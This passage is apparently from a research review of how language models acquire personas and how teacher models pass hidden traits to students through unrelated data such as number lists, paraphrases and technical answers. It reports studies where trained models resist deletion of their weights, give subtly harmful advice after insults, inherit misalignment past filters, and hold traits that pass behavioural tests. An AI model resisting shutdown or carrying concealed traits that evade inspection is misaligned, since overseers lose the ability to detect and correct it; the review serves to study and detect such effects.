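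### A student trained only on technical text

The theory of Marks and colleagues suggests a prediction about a student trained only on technical text, though they don't make it themselves. If human experts wrote the corpus and a developer removed the people from it, the student would have few characters to draw on, mostly authors who explain, prove and answer. Post-training would have to build an assistant from those. If a chat model wrote the corpus, the student would have trained on the assistant's voice throughout, and a little post-training, or even a chat template alone, might be enough to bring the character out.

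A model trained on web text predicts better if it infers who is speaking, because a chemist and a comedian would continue the same sentence differently. When one chat model wrote the whole corpus, the author is always the same, so training does little to make the student represent that author as one speaker among many. The author's habits may instead become the student's default way of writing. This could produce a model that writes like an assistant without claiming to be anyone, somewhat as phi-1.5 does in its conversations.

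A model without characters might still have goals. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, without any human examples. Any goal-directedness in those networks can't come from characters in text. A developer who used a lot of reinforcement learning to make a restricted model better at proofs would have to consider separately whether that training could give it goals.

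### The Assistant Axis in base models

To look for traces of the assistant's character in models that had not yet been post-trained, Lu and colleagues first computed a direction that represents the assistant inside a chat model. They had the chat model play 275 roles and collected 1,200 replies for each by combining five instructions with 240 questions. A second model removed the replies that did not play the role. They then averaged the chat model's internal activity over each role's remaining replies, and over replies it gave as the default assistant. The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average minus the mean of the role averages.

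They then added the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the internal activity of the base versions as these completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each opening at each strength. Moving towards the assistant end of the axis produced more speakers with supportive and professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and more who called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Speakers with a spiritual or religious purpose became much rarer.

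Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis draws mainly on helpful human types and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because few texts that begin "My job is to" are about machines. These openings would tend to produce human speakers even if the base model already connected the axis with AI.

Other results do suggest that a chat model's identity as an AI is only loosely attached. Asked for its name while playing a debugger, Qwen 3 32B normally said it was Qwen. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant persona, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

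The assistant persona has human origins, which makes its source material hard to remove. In Gemma 2 27B, the five roles furthest towards the assistant-like end of the main direction were engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner and forecaster. People in these roles write technical text, so a filter that removed novels, biographies and forum arguments would leave the writers who most resemble the assistant.

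Character traits also form early. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted directions for four traits from successive checkpoints of the base model OLMo-3-7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and some could still steer the finished chat model. The direction for evil, which is common online and simple to portray, reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. A developer who teaches a student English on ordinary web text before switching to technical text can therefore expect the student to have some character traits already.

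### Reflections inserted on purpose

The experiment by Minder and colleagues is the closest to creating persona residue deliberately. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion. In the larger corpus, they added a first-person reflection, averaging 53 tokens, to each of 51.4 million documents. About half of the annotated text was harmful, and the rest was a random sample of harmless text. Each reflection appeared with a special marker at a random point in the document and commented on the text before it.

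The controls had no reflections, ignored the harmful documents during training, or received reflections only in the final stage of pretraining. The table shows, in percentage points, how much better models did than these controls when they received reflections from the start of pretraining.

| Test and comparison | 1.7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in moral dilemmas, compared with no reflections | about 2 | 18 |
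| Avoiding risky choices in moral dilemmas, compared with late reflections | about 4 | 19 |
| Harder questions about the principles, compared with late reflections | about 7 | 14 |

The benefit was greater in the larger model, but that model also had five times as much data, so we can't tell whether size or data was responsible. For resisting jailbreaks, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones.

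Much of the effect depended on what Minder and colleagues call persona binding, in which post-training connects the assistant to the character from pretraining. In their standard post-training set of 300,000 conversations, the model that had written the reflections also wrote the answers, following the same principles. When they used the original answers from public datasets instead, the advantage on moral dilemmas did not appear. Using the special marker again in post-training made little difference.

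The character remained even when it did not show. In another test, the researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular principle. Models with early reflections still cited that principle at an average of 21% of their usual rate, while models without reflections never did.

Because of persona binding, a character from the corpus may stay inactive if the developer skips post-training. An ordinary post-training set is more likely to bring it out, because chat models write many of the answers in such sets and their voice is probably close to that of accidental residue.

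First-person wording seemed to matter too. The smaller model followed the principles little better when trained on third-person reflections or plain summaries than when trained without reflections. After later training on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material, all the larger models followed the principles less well and made more risky choices, but those with early reflections still did better than those without.

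Accidental residue is much sparser than this. If 2% of Cosmopedia's files, which average about 830 tokens, ended with a 15-token offer of help, those offers would make up about 0.036% of the text. That is roughly a fifteenth of the share that Minder and colleagues used, and an offer of help expresses no principles. A corpus where every solution has the assistant's tone could have a larger effect, but Minder and colleagues did not test tone.

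### Self-descriptions and stories

Far less text can change a model's self-conception if it isn't mixed with other data. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models on short answers about what "I" refers to. One set of 1,200 dialogues identified the model with its weights, another with the currently running process, and others with its model family, its goal or its preferences. Hao and Ho filtered out any answer that expressed a wish, an intention or a value.

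The models nevertheless changed what they objected to. Those taught that they were their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights, and those taught that they were the running process became 52 points more likely to reject ending it. They objected less often to losing most other things, so they had not become more resistant to change in general.

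A line in a reasoning trace such as "I'm a language model, and I often slip on multiplication" is the same sort of statement. But 1,200 dialogues devoted to such statements expose a model to far more of them than a few lines scattered through a mechanics corpus. The models trained on the dialogues also already had a character that the dialogues could redefine.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned the chat models GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on third-person stories about people, with no self-description by an AI. In one experiment, a helpful character's posture and gestures showed that they liked or disliked working on spreadsheets. The character never said so and always gave good advice. When Kimi-K2.6 then had to choose between spreadsheet tasks and emotional support, it chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after training on stories that implied liking them, 16% after stories that implied disliking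 them, and 43% after neutral stories.

In another experiment, 100 of 6,000 stories had a helper who gave subtly harmful advice after an insult. GPT-4.1 went on to do the same in 16% of conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite.

Characters who resembled the assistant had more influence. When helpful and dismissive characters had different verbal quirks, Kimi-K2.6 picked up the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive one's in about 10%. GPT-4.1 copied helpers from elite universities 49.6% of the time and otherwise identical helpers from less prestigious ones 21.7% of the time. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about humans. A patient human tutor in a textbook dialogue might therefore influence a student model more than a shopper in a word problem would,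 even if the developer had deleted every mention of AI.

The researchers think their results complicate the persona selection model. A story about two people gives no direct evidence of what the assistant is like, and a habit of talking about bees when told not to do something doesn't belong to any familiar character. They suggest that the model matches its current situation to similar situations in the training text, regardless of who was speaking. If they are right, a student model could pick up an assistant's habits without representing itself as the assistant.

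The effect also occurred in a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which the researchers trained on the stories without a chat template. When they later introduced a helpful character in a prompt, it took on the quirks of the helpful people in the stories. But the effect was much weaker when they mixed the stories with text like pretraining data. Dilution may also be why third-person reflections had so little effect in Minder and colleagues' corpus.

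### Removing people and adding a narrator

Two claims matter for a technical corpus: that removing people from it removes the material for a persona, and that persona residue can bring a narrator back. No one has tested the first claim directly.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered discussion of AI out of a general web corpus, flagging 9.3% of the pretraining data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without that material, then gave the models scenarios in which an AI could behave well or badly. The base model trained on the unfiltered data chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the one trained on the filtered data. When the researchers kept the unfiltered corpus and added about 1% of synthetic text about well-behaved AIs, the rate fell to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

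The filter left text about people and some basic knowledge of AI in the corpus, and the test prompts described the models as AI assistants. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model without that material would identify as an assistant. It does show that adding a small amount of text about AI can have a larger effect than removing much more of it. This is a risk for developers who carefully filter a corpus and then replace the removed text with a chat model's writing.

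The second claim has better support, from Minder and colleagues, Hao and Ho, and *Story Imprinting*. But all three studies used either general corpora or existing models, mostly chat models, that had already learned a lot about people. They show that added text can shape a character when the training data also includes plenty of material about people.

In a corpus with almost no people, the same residue might be stronger, because no other narrator would compete with it. It might also be weaker, because a student model that has learned nothing about helping or wanting can learn little from "Let me know if you'd like to see the overdamped case too!" except where the sentence goes. Testing this would require training models from scratch on copies of a technical corpus without people, some with first-person remarks added, and then giving every model the same post-training.

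## Traits carried by text that never mentions them

A student model trained on a synthetic corpus might pick up traits of the teacher model that wrote it, even if a developer first deletes every greeting, refusal and "as an AI". This is called subliminal learning, and it occurs when a student acquires a teacher's trait from text that has no apparent connection to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

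### The owl experiment

In the best-known version, the teacher and the student are copies of the same chat model. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards the 23–38% of replies that aren't plain lists of numbers. The student trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies without seeing the owl prompt. A control copy trains on numbers that the model wrote without the prompt.

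The researchers then ask the students about their favourite animal. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. This comparison matters because, as *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out, fine-tuning on any data is likely to shift answers to open-ended questions like this one.

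Preferences also passed through code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems, though the strength of the effect varied by animal. Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned a teacher to be broadly misaligned, and students picked up its misaligned behaviour from number sequences, even after a filter removed numbers with negative associations. Mathematical reasoning traces also passed on misalignment. The headline of Hughes's news report, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, comes from one student's answer.

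*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment on open models and found the same general result. In its test with politicians, a Qwen student trained on ordinary numbers named Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while one trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. Chess moves also transmitted traits, though less well than numbers.

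But the effect varied by trait and model. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals, and Mistral's Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait. A developer can't assume that a result for one trait or model will hold for another.

### The argument from a shared start

A short calculation shows why it helps if the teacher and student start as the same model. Suppose the teacher's weights are the starting weights plus a small change d. Its outputs on the training prompts then differ from the starting model's by approximately Jd, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes.

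If the student has moved by s from the same starting point, its outputs have changed by approximately Js. Half the squared error between student and teacher is ½‖Js − Jd‖², and its gradient with respect to s is Jᵀ(Js − Jd). Before training, s is zero, so the gradient is −JᵀJd. One gradient step of size α therefore moves the student by

αJᵀJd.

To see whether this is towards the teacher, take its inner product with d:

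d · (αJᵀJd) = α(Jd) · (Jd) = α‖Jd‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The result is zero only if Jd is zero, which means, to this approximation, the teacher and the starting model give the same outputs on the training prompts. The subject of the prompts doesn't enter the calculation.

If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step on some loss, d points in a direction that lowers that loss, so the student's step also lowers it or leaves it unchanged. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) similarly summarises the theorem that Cloud and colleagues proved: if the student and teacher start from the same parameters, a small enough imitation step on any data can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's loss.

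This doesn't prove that every trait transfers. For example, if a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and d = (3, −1), then Jd = 1, and with α = 0.1 the student moves by (0.1, 0.2). The inner product with d is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is positive as expected. But the second weight increased in the student and decreased in the teacher. If a fondness for owls depended only on that weight, the student would have moved away from the teacher on that trait while moving towards the teacher overall.

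The size of the effect is also unknown. If J_q is the Jacobian for a question about animals, the step changes the student's answer by αJ_qJᵀJd. The product J_qJᵀ is a neural tangent kernel, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) uses to analyse subliminal learning. The kernel measures how much a step on one prompt changes the output on another, and it could be close to zero when one prompt is about numbers and the other is about owls.

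The calculation also differs from the actual experiments. It covers one small step towards the teacher's full outputs, whereas real students take many steps on sampled and filtered text. A teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the starting model, so d is zero unless some change in weights would have the same effect as the prompt. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the update to each weight separately, which can turn a positive inner product into a negative one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that plain gradient descent, the method in the calculation, didn't produce subliminal learning in the language models it tested, though an adaptive optimizer did.

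Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, turned the same idea into a test, using the cosine of the angle between the student's first update and the teacher's change. In a controlled setting where the trait depended on the shared starting weights, the cosine predicted transfer with a rank correlation of about 0.95. It didn't reliably predict transfer in pretrained language models, because the single-word traits Madl studied there spread through relationships in the vocabulary that don't depend on the starting weights.

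Trait transfer also depends on more than whether two models began with the same random weights. In the Pythia models, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found stronger transfer within one model than between models that began with the same weights but saw their training data in a different order.

The case closest to synthetic textbooks is a base model trained on text from its own chat version, which Vo and colleagues mention as an existing practice. Here d is everything that post-training changed, including the assistant persona. The calculation suggests that even a chapter on optics would pull the base model slightly towards the chat model. Post-training is not a small change, though, so the calculation is a reason to run the experiment rather than a prediction of its result.

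### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues came closest to testing rephrased textbooks. They began with 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes use lenses. GPT-4.1 nano then paraphrased each sentence about 15 times, with a system prompt saying that it loved a particular animal. It was instructed to preserve the meaning and to treat its own views as irrelevant.

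A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also removed refusals, comments about the task and paraphrases containing words related to the animal. A third model rescored samples of the accepted paraphrases from the dolphin and eagle sets and rejected only about 2%. Each student, also GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 paraphrases and then answered each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times.

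In another version, the sentences were hostile to the teacher's favourite animal. A dolphin-loving teacher had to paraphrase lines such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, these teachers' students chose the favourite animal than students of a teacher with no stated preference did.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
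|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

Among the accepted paraphrases they checked, the researchers found seven softened or reversed sentences about dolphins and two about eagles, less than half a percent in each case, so the teacher did not simply soften the insults. Hostile paraphrases from the neutral teacher left the preference about where it started, which shows that reading about dolphins wasn't enough to make students like them.

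A developer who has a chat model rephrase physics pages therefore can't rule out transfer by checking that the physics is the same. However, the study tested preferences for animals such as dolphins, which is limited evidence about whether an assistant persona would transfer. Only two of the five animal preferences transferred strongly, the researchers had no human ratings of how faithful the paraphrases were, and the student models trained on this data alone for 10 passes. The teacher model's instructions also gave it an unusual preference, whereas a developer would normally just ask for a paraphrase.

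### Divergence tokens and steering vectors

An early explanation of subliminal learning was that some numbers are entangled with some animals inside a model. In Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers*, telling a model to love the number 087 raised "owl" from a 1% probability to one of its five most likely answers to a question about its favourite animal. But Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues later showed that preferences still transfer when the training data contains no entangled numbers.

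Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Suppose an owl-loving and a cat-loving teacher would both continue a list with 412 and 533, but one would then write 654 and the other 648. Only the third number distinguishes the two teachers. When the researchers excluded divergence tokens from the training loss, most of the transfer disappeared. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) estimated which tokens influenced the student most. For most animals these were largely the divergence tokens, though divergence tokens explained less in OLMo.

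In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) looked for divergence tokens in technical answers. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk human harm to meet a business goal. Both versions answered science and engineering questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that every version could solve. The student models, which came from other starting models, then chose between business goals and human safety in unrelated scenarios.

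The Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm in 58.7% of scenarios, compared with 31.0% for the student of the harm-accepting teacher. Divergence tokens made up only about 2% of the teachers' text, and they were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Excluding them reduced the gap between the students by 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and 64% for Granite-4.1-8B, compared with excluding the same number of random tokens. So these tokens carry much of the signal in technical prose too, but a significant gap remained for both models.

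Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but they don't explain how a few odd number choices could become a preference for owls. Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. To find the teacher's vector, they measured the model's activity at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, with and without the trait prompt, and took the average difference. Removing this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. When they added the vector to a model without the prompt, that model's numbers passed on the trait.

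The student's activity shifted in a similar direction during training, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait. The theory also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally learned to prefer the ones that a vector could make the model prefer. Preferences for the other four, including raccoons and giraffes, did not transfer.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, partly disagree with Blank and colleagues. When they gave the teacher its preference by adding a vector, the student learned something close to that vector. When they used a system prompt instead, the student acquired the preference but showed no sign of the vector. The two groups may have been looking for different vectors, because Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests like "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the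 trait prompt itself. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on data from a prompted teacher.

They also found that adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the link between owls and the numbers were meaningful, noise should have weakened it. The result suggests that much of the link is an accident of one particular set of weights. If so, a reader could not spot it by studying the numbers.

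### The dispute over LoRA

Most of this research trained students with LoRA, which adds a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The rank of that product limits how many independent directions the adjustment can have. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank and found that transfer rose and then fell. A Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training, 1.0% after training at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

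The proposed explanation is that at certain LoRA ranks, the student can match the teacher's numbers only through a change that also gives it the teacher's preference for the animal. This matters for synthetic textbooks because developers who pretrain on them update all the weights.

Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences with full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama and OLMo. However, students could still learn a weaker and less consistent version of the teacher's vector, so the trait may be present but too faint to notice. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show more directly that transfer does not require LoRA. In one experiment, they trained only the embedding matrix, which turns each token into numbers at the start of the network. Transfer was stronger than with the usual method, and it appeared in two Llama models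 that had shown almost none.

So traits can transfer without LoRA, although training only the embeddings also restricts what can change. The evidence on full training comes from short fine-tuning runs on number lists, which are very different from pretraining on billions of tokens of textbooks. This evidence is mildly reassuring for a developer who plans that kind of pretraining, and much less so for one who adapts an existing model with LoRA.

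Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depends on the system prompt. The wolf figures above come from students trained and tested with Qwen's default prompt, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." When tested without a system prompt, the rank-32 student named wolves only 12.9% of the time. In other experiments, switching off the LoRA adjustment only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. The student's preference was tied to the name the prompt gave it, so a developer who tested it under another prompt would have seen very little of that preference.

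### Ten generations of students

Synthetic text from one student model can train the next, so a trait might fade or build up across generations. Vo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy then wrote the numbers for the next, and so on for ten generations, in each of three chains.

The first teachers mentioned owls every time they were asked to choose an animal. After one generation the rate was 55.6%, and after ten it was 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The students' internal activity also shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. In the tenth generation this shift was still about 57% as large as the teachers', and by then it was declining slowly.

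When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted on every test question. Adding a student's shift to the original model made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers under the same empty system prompt. A student can therefore pass a behavioural test and still contain the trait.

The design of these chains made a trait more likely to persist. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, and each student trained only on its predecessor's text. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, so the filter left little to train on and the trait disappeared immediately.

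### Reading the trait from the data

Ordinary inspection rarely detects these traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists written by a panda-loving teacher from those written by the control. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Hu and colleagues got much further by using the model that wrote the data. Suppose a teacher with a secret system prompt s\* wrote a dataset. For any candidate prompt s, the same model's average loss on the dataset is the entropy of the teacher's replies plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the replies under s\* and those under s. The entropy doesn't depend on s, and the divergence is never negative and is zero when s equals s\*. With enough data, no other prompt can predict the text better than the one that produced it, so one can look for the hidden trait by searching for the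 prompt with the lowest loss.

The SALVE method first finds a string of artificial token values that predicts the data well. It then has the model put that string into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. Across four animals, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal, while seven of the eight earlier methods tested never did. The prompt recovered from the cat data described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". SALVE even found the animal in data that had not changed the student model's behaviour.

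In mixtures with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same dilution at which students began to prefer it. SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. An assistant persona comes from post-training rather than a short instruction, so there may be no single sentence that describes it well. If a search returned "You are a helpful assistant", the result would be accurate, but the developer would already know it.

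Checking the student for only one expected trait can also miss what it learned. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference sometimes raised a related preference in the student more than it raised the same preference.

### From favourite animals to identity

Most of these experiments test for a favourite animal. According to a Nature Asia press summary, Cloud and colleagues consider such traits simplistic and want research on more complex ones. It is also uncertain whether students acquire a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) argues that a student of an owl-loving teacher may just be more likely to mention owls, without preferring them. But Blank and colleagues note that a student asked for its least favourite animal never names the teacher's favourite.

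Misalignment and the attitude to harm that Tang and Yen studied are closer to a persona, but neither is a self-conception. Zhong tested identity directly in *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*. Zhong collected answers to the same 1,000 everyday requests from several chat models, removed anything that named a model or company, and fine-tuned open models on each set. This is very close to the controlled experiment that the studies of mistaken identity lacked.

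The base model OLMo-3-32B claimed to be Claude in 2.8% of replies after training on human answers, and in 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's. It claimed to be GPT in 45.5% of replies after training on human answers, and in 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect. Zhong ran each setup only once and asked 22 questions eight times each, but the largest differences are too big to be noise from sampling replies.

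Zhong doubts that this is the same process as the owl experiment. Models have probably been trained on enough of Claude's writing from the web to associate its style with the name Claude. When another model rewrote the Claude answers in crude "caveman" English, the effect almost vanished in two of the three students tested. Most of the signal was therefore in the style, which a reader could in principle notice.

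A follow-up, *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, complicates this. It trained students on text that chat models had written while imitating each other. The students' writing moved measurably towards the imitated model, but their claims to be that model rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Their claims to be the model that had actually written the text were still 17.7 points more frequent than after training on human answers, though part of that gap arises because human answers suppress claims of identity in general. Even so, students don't seem to have picked up the writer's identity from the style that the classifiers could detect.

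A model may also adopt another assistant's identity only superficially. A large Qwen model claimed to be Claude in 40.3% of replies but kept its own positions on sensitive questions about China. All five of its answers about Taiwan called it an inalienable part of China.

Neither study used technical text, and except for Pythia, one of Zhong's base models, the student models in both were pretrained on text about AI systems. Pythia's training text dates from before chatbots were common online, and it was the only one of Zhong's base models whose claims to be GPT did not clearly increase after training on GPT-4o's answers. A domain-restricted model would similarly have no name to connect to the assistant's style, though it could still learn the style.

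## Whether hidden traits reach a model of a different lineage

A technical model trained from scratch starts from random weights, so it shares none with the chat model that wrote its textbooks. The calculation for teachers and students that start from the same weights doesn't cover this case. If hidden traits can pass between unrelated models, a corpus could pass every filter and still change the student. Otherwise, the developer needs to worry only about wording and tone, which people can find.

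The first evidence suggested that hidden traits don't reach a model of a different lineage. According to Anthropic's summary of the original number experiments, students did not reliably pick up an animal preference from a teacher built on a different base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model).

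Hadley and Gultepe's explanation requires the teacher and student to share starting weights. They treat the teacher as close to a random network, which turns a preference into an arbitrary shift in the numbers. Only a student with the same network can recover the preference from that shift.

### Pythia and OLMo

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested this requirement by varying how closely the teacher and student were related. Many of the models were versions of Pythia-160M, a small base model. Its PolyPythia variants were trained on the same data in a different order, and some also had different starting weights. Three variants were meant to differ only in their starting weights, but after the first training step they contained the original model's weights, so the researchers trained two replacements. They also used a larger Pythia model and several OLMo models with about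 a billion parameters each, which other developers had trained on different corpora.

Each teacher learned to prefer one animal from 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", completed with that animal's name. Students then trained on the teacher's filtered number lists, as in the owl experiment. The researchers measured the probability each student gave to the animal's name at the end of 50 new sentences. Each student had a control trained with the same settings on numbers from a model without the preference.

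The researchers tried many training settings and looked for exceedances, meaning students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control did. An average over all students could miss an effect that appeared only under some settings. Gains in the table are in percentage points over the matched control.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those | Largest gain |
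|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
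| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Even the weakest rows exceed what chance would produce. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 students beat every control. When the researchers shuffled the results 20,000 times, 95% of the shuffles gave 229 or fewer such students. Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require shared starting weights, contrary to Hadley and Gultepe's account.

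However, the effect between unrelated models was usually small. Before training, the 160-million-parameter models gave the chosen animals probabilities between 0.11% and 1.24%, so a gain of 0.8 percentage points still leaves the animal an unlikely answer. The medians also exclude the students that failed to beat every control, so a typical student gained less. Some of the largest gains in Pythia came after long training that made the student worse at predicting text in general, though OLMo students got only slightly worse.

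The shared property that matters most differs between the two model families. In Pythia, sharing the starting weights helped transfer much more than sharing the data order. In OLMo, sharing the starting weights without the corpus was no better than sharing neither. A model trained from scratch on synthetic textbooks would normally share neither starting weights nor corpus with its teacher, so the rows for unrelated models are the closest comparison. But Pythia and OLMo have similar tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), and a new technical model might have a different one.

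### What the numbers carry

The researchers also tested whether the frequency of each number alone could pass on a preference. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's sequences. They then replaced every number in the untuned model's sequences with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, so that no number depended on the prompt or on its neighbours.

Without the original order of the teacher's numbers, Pythia students that shared the teacher's base model still acquired 40–92% of the preference they had acquired from its real sequences, compared with only 5–36% for OLMo students. Earlier experiments with larger chat models had shuffled a teacher's numbers among its replies and lost most of the effect. The Pythia figures may be high partly because its teachers wrote so little. The median dog-loving teacher produced only about two numbers per sequence,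 so there was very little order to destroy.

Any model can learn how common a number is, and a developer could measure that frequency. But learning that 412 is common explains a student's fondness for dogs only if the student already links 412 with dogs. The teachers and students in this test also shared a base model, so the test doesn't show whether number frequencies can pass a preference to a student with an unrelated base model.

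### Learning from probabilities

A student model trained on a textbook sees only the words the teacher chose, but in soft-label distillation it also learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next tokens. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* had students continue passages of ordinary text, then trained them to match the teacher's probabilities at each position. A filter excluded continuations that mentioned animals.

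A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Among the small Pythia models, sharing a base model did not consistently help transfer from teacher to student.

Much of this transfer probably isn't hidden in the same sense as in the number experiments. A bear-loving teacher can give the word "bear" extra probability in a passage that never mentions bears, and the student can learn directly from that. When the researchers left animal names out of the comparison, in a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, though some still passed between copies of the same model. Training only on saved text doesn't expose the student to these probabilities.

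Transfer also depended on its direction. Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. In 13 of the 30 pairs, a teacher made from a different base model passed on more than one made from the student's own. A developer who finds that a teacher's text has little effect on a copy of the teacher therefore can't conclude that the text is safe for other models.

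### Two null results

Blank and colleagues, who explain subliminal learning in terms of steering vectors, trained Qwen students on number lists from OLMo teachers and OLMo students on lists from Qwen teachers. They found no transfer in either direction. Qwen named cats in 2.0% of answers before training on the OLMo teachers' numbers and in 1.2% afterward. The rate for dogs fell from 10.1% to 5.2%, and the rate for tigers fell from 8.4% to 2.6%.

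All three rates fell, possibly because training on any number list makes Qwen less likely to name these animals. Training a Qwen student on numbers from an OLMo teacher with no preference would test this, but Blank and colleagues report only the rates before training for comparison. Their result rules out a large effect, but not a gain of a point or two over such a control, which is about what the Pythia and OLMo study found. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also report what they describe as weak transfer between different base models.

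In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. They trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, then had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions. They removed anything that mentioned spelling or counting letters. In their strongest setup, a student from the same base model went from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy at counting letters. In an earlier version of the experiment, a control trained on the untuned model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

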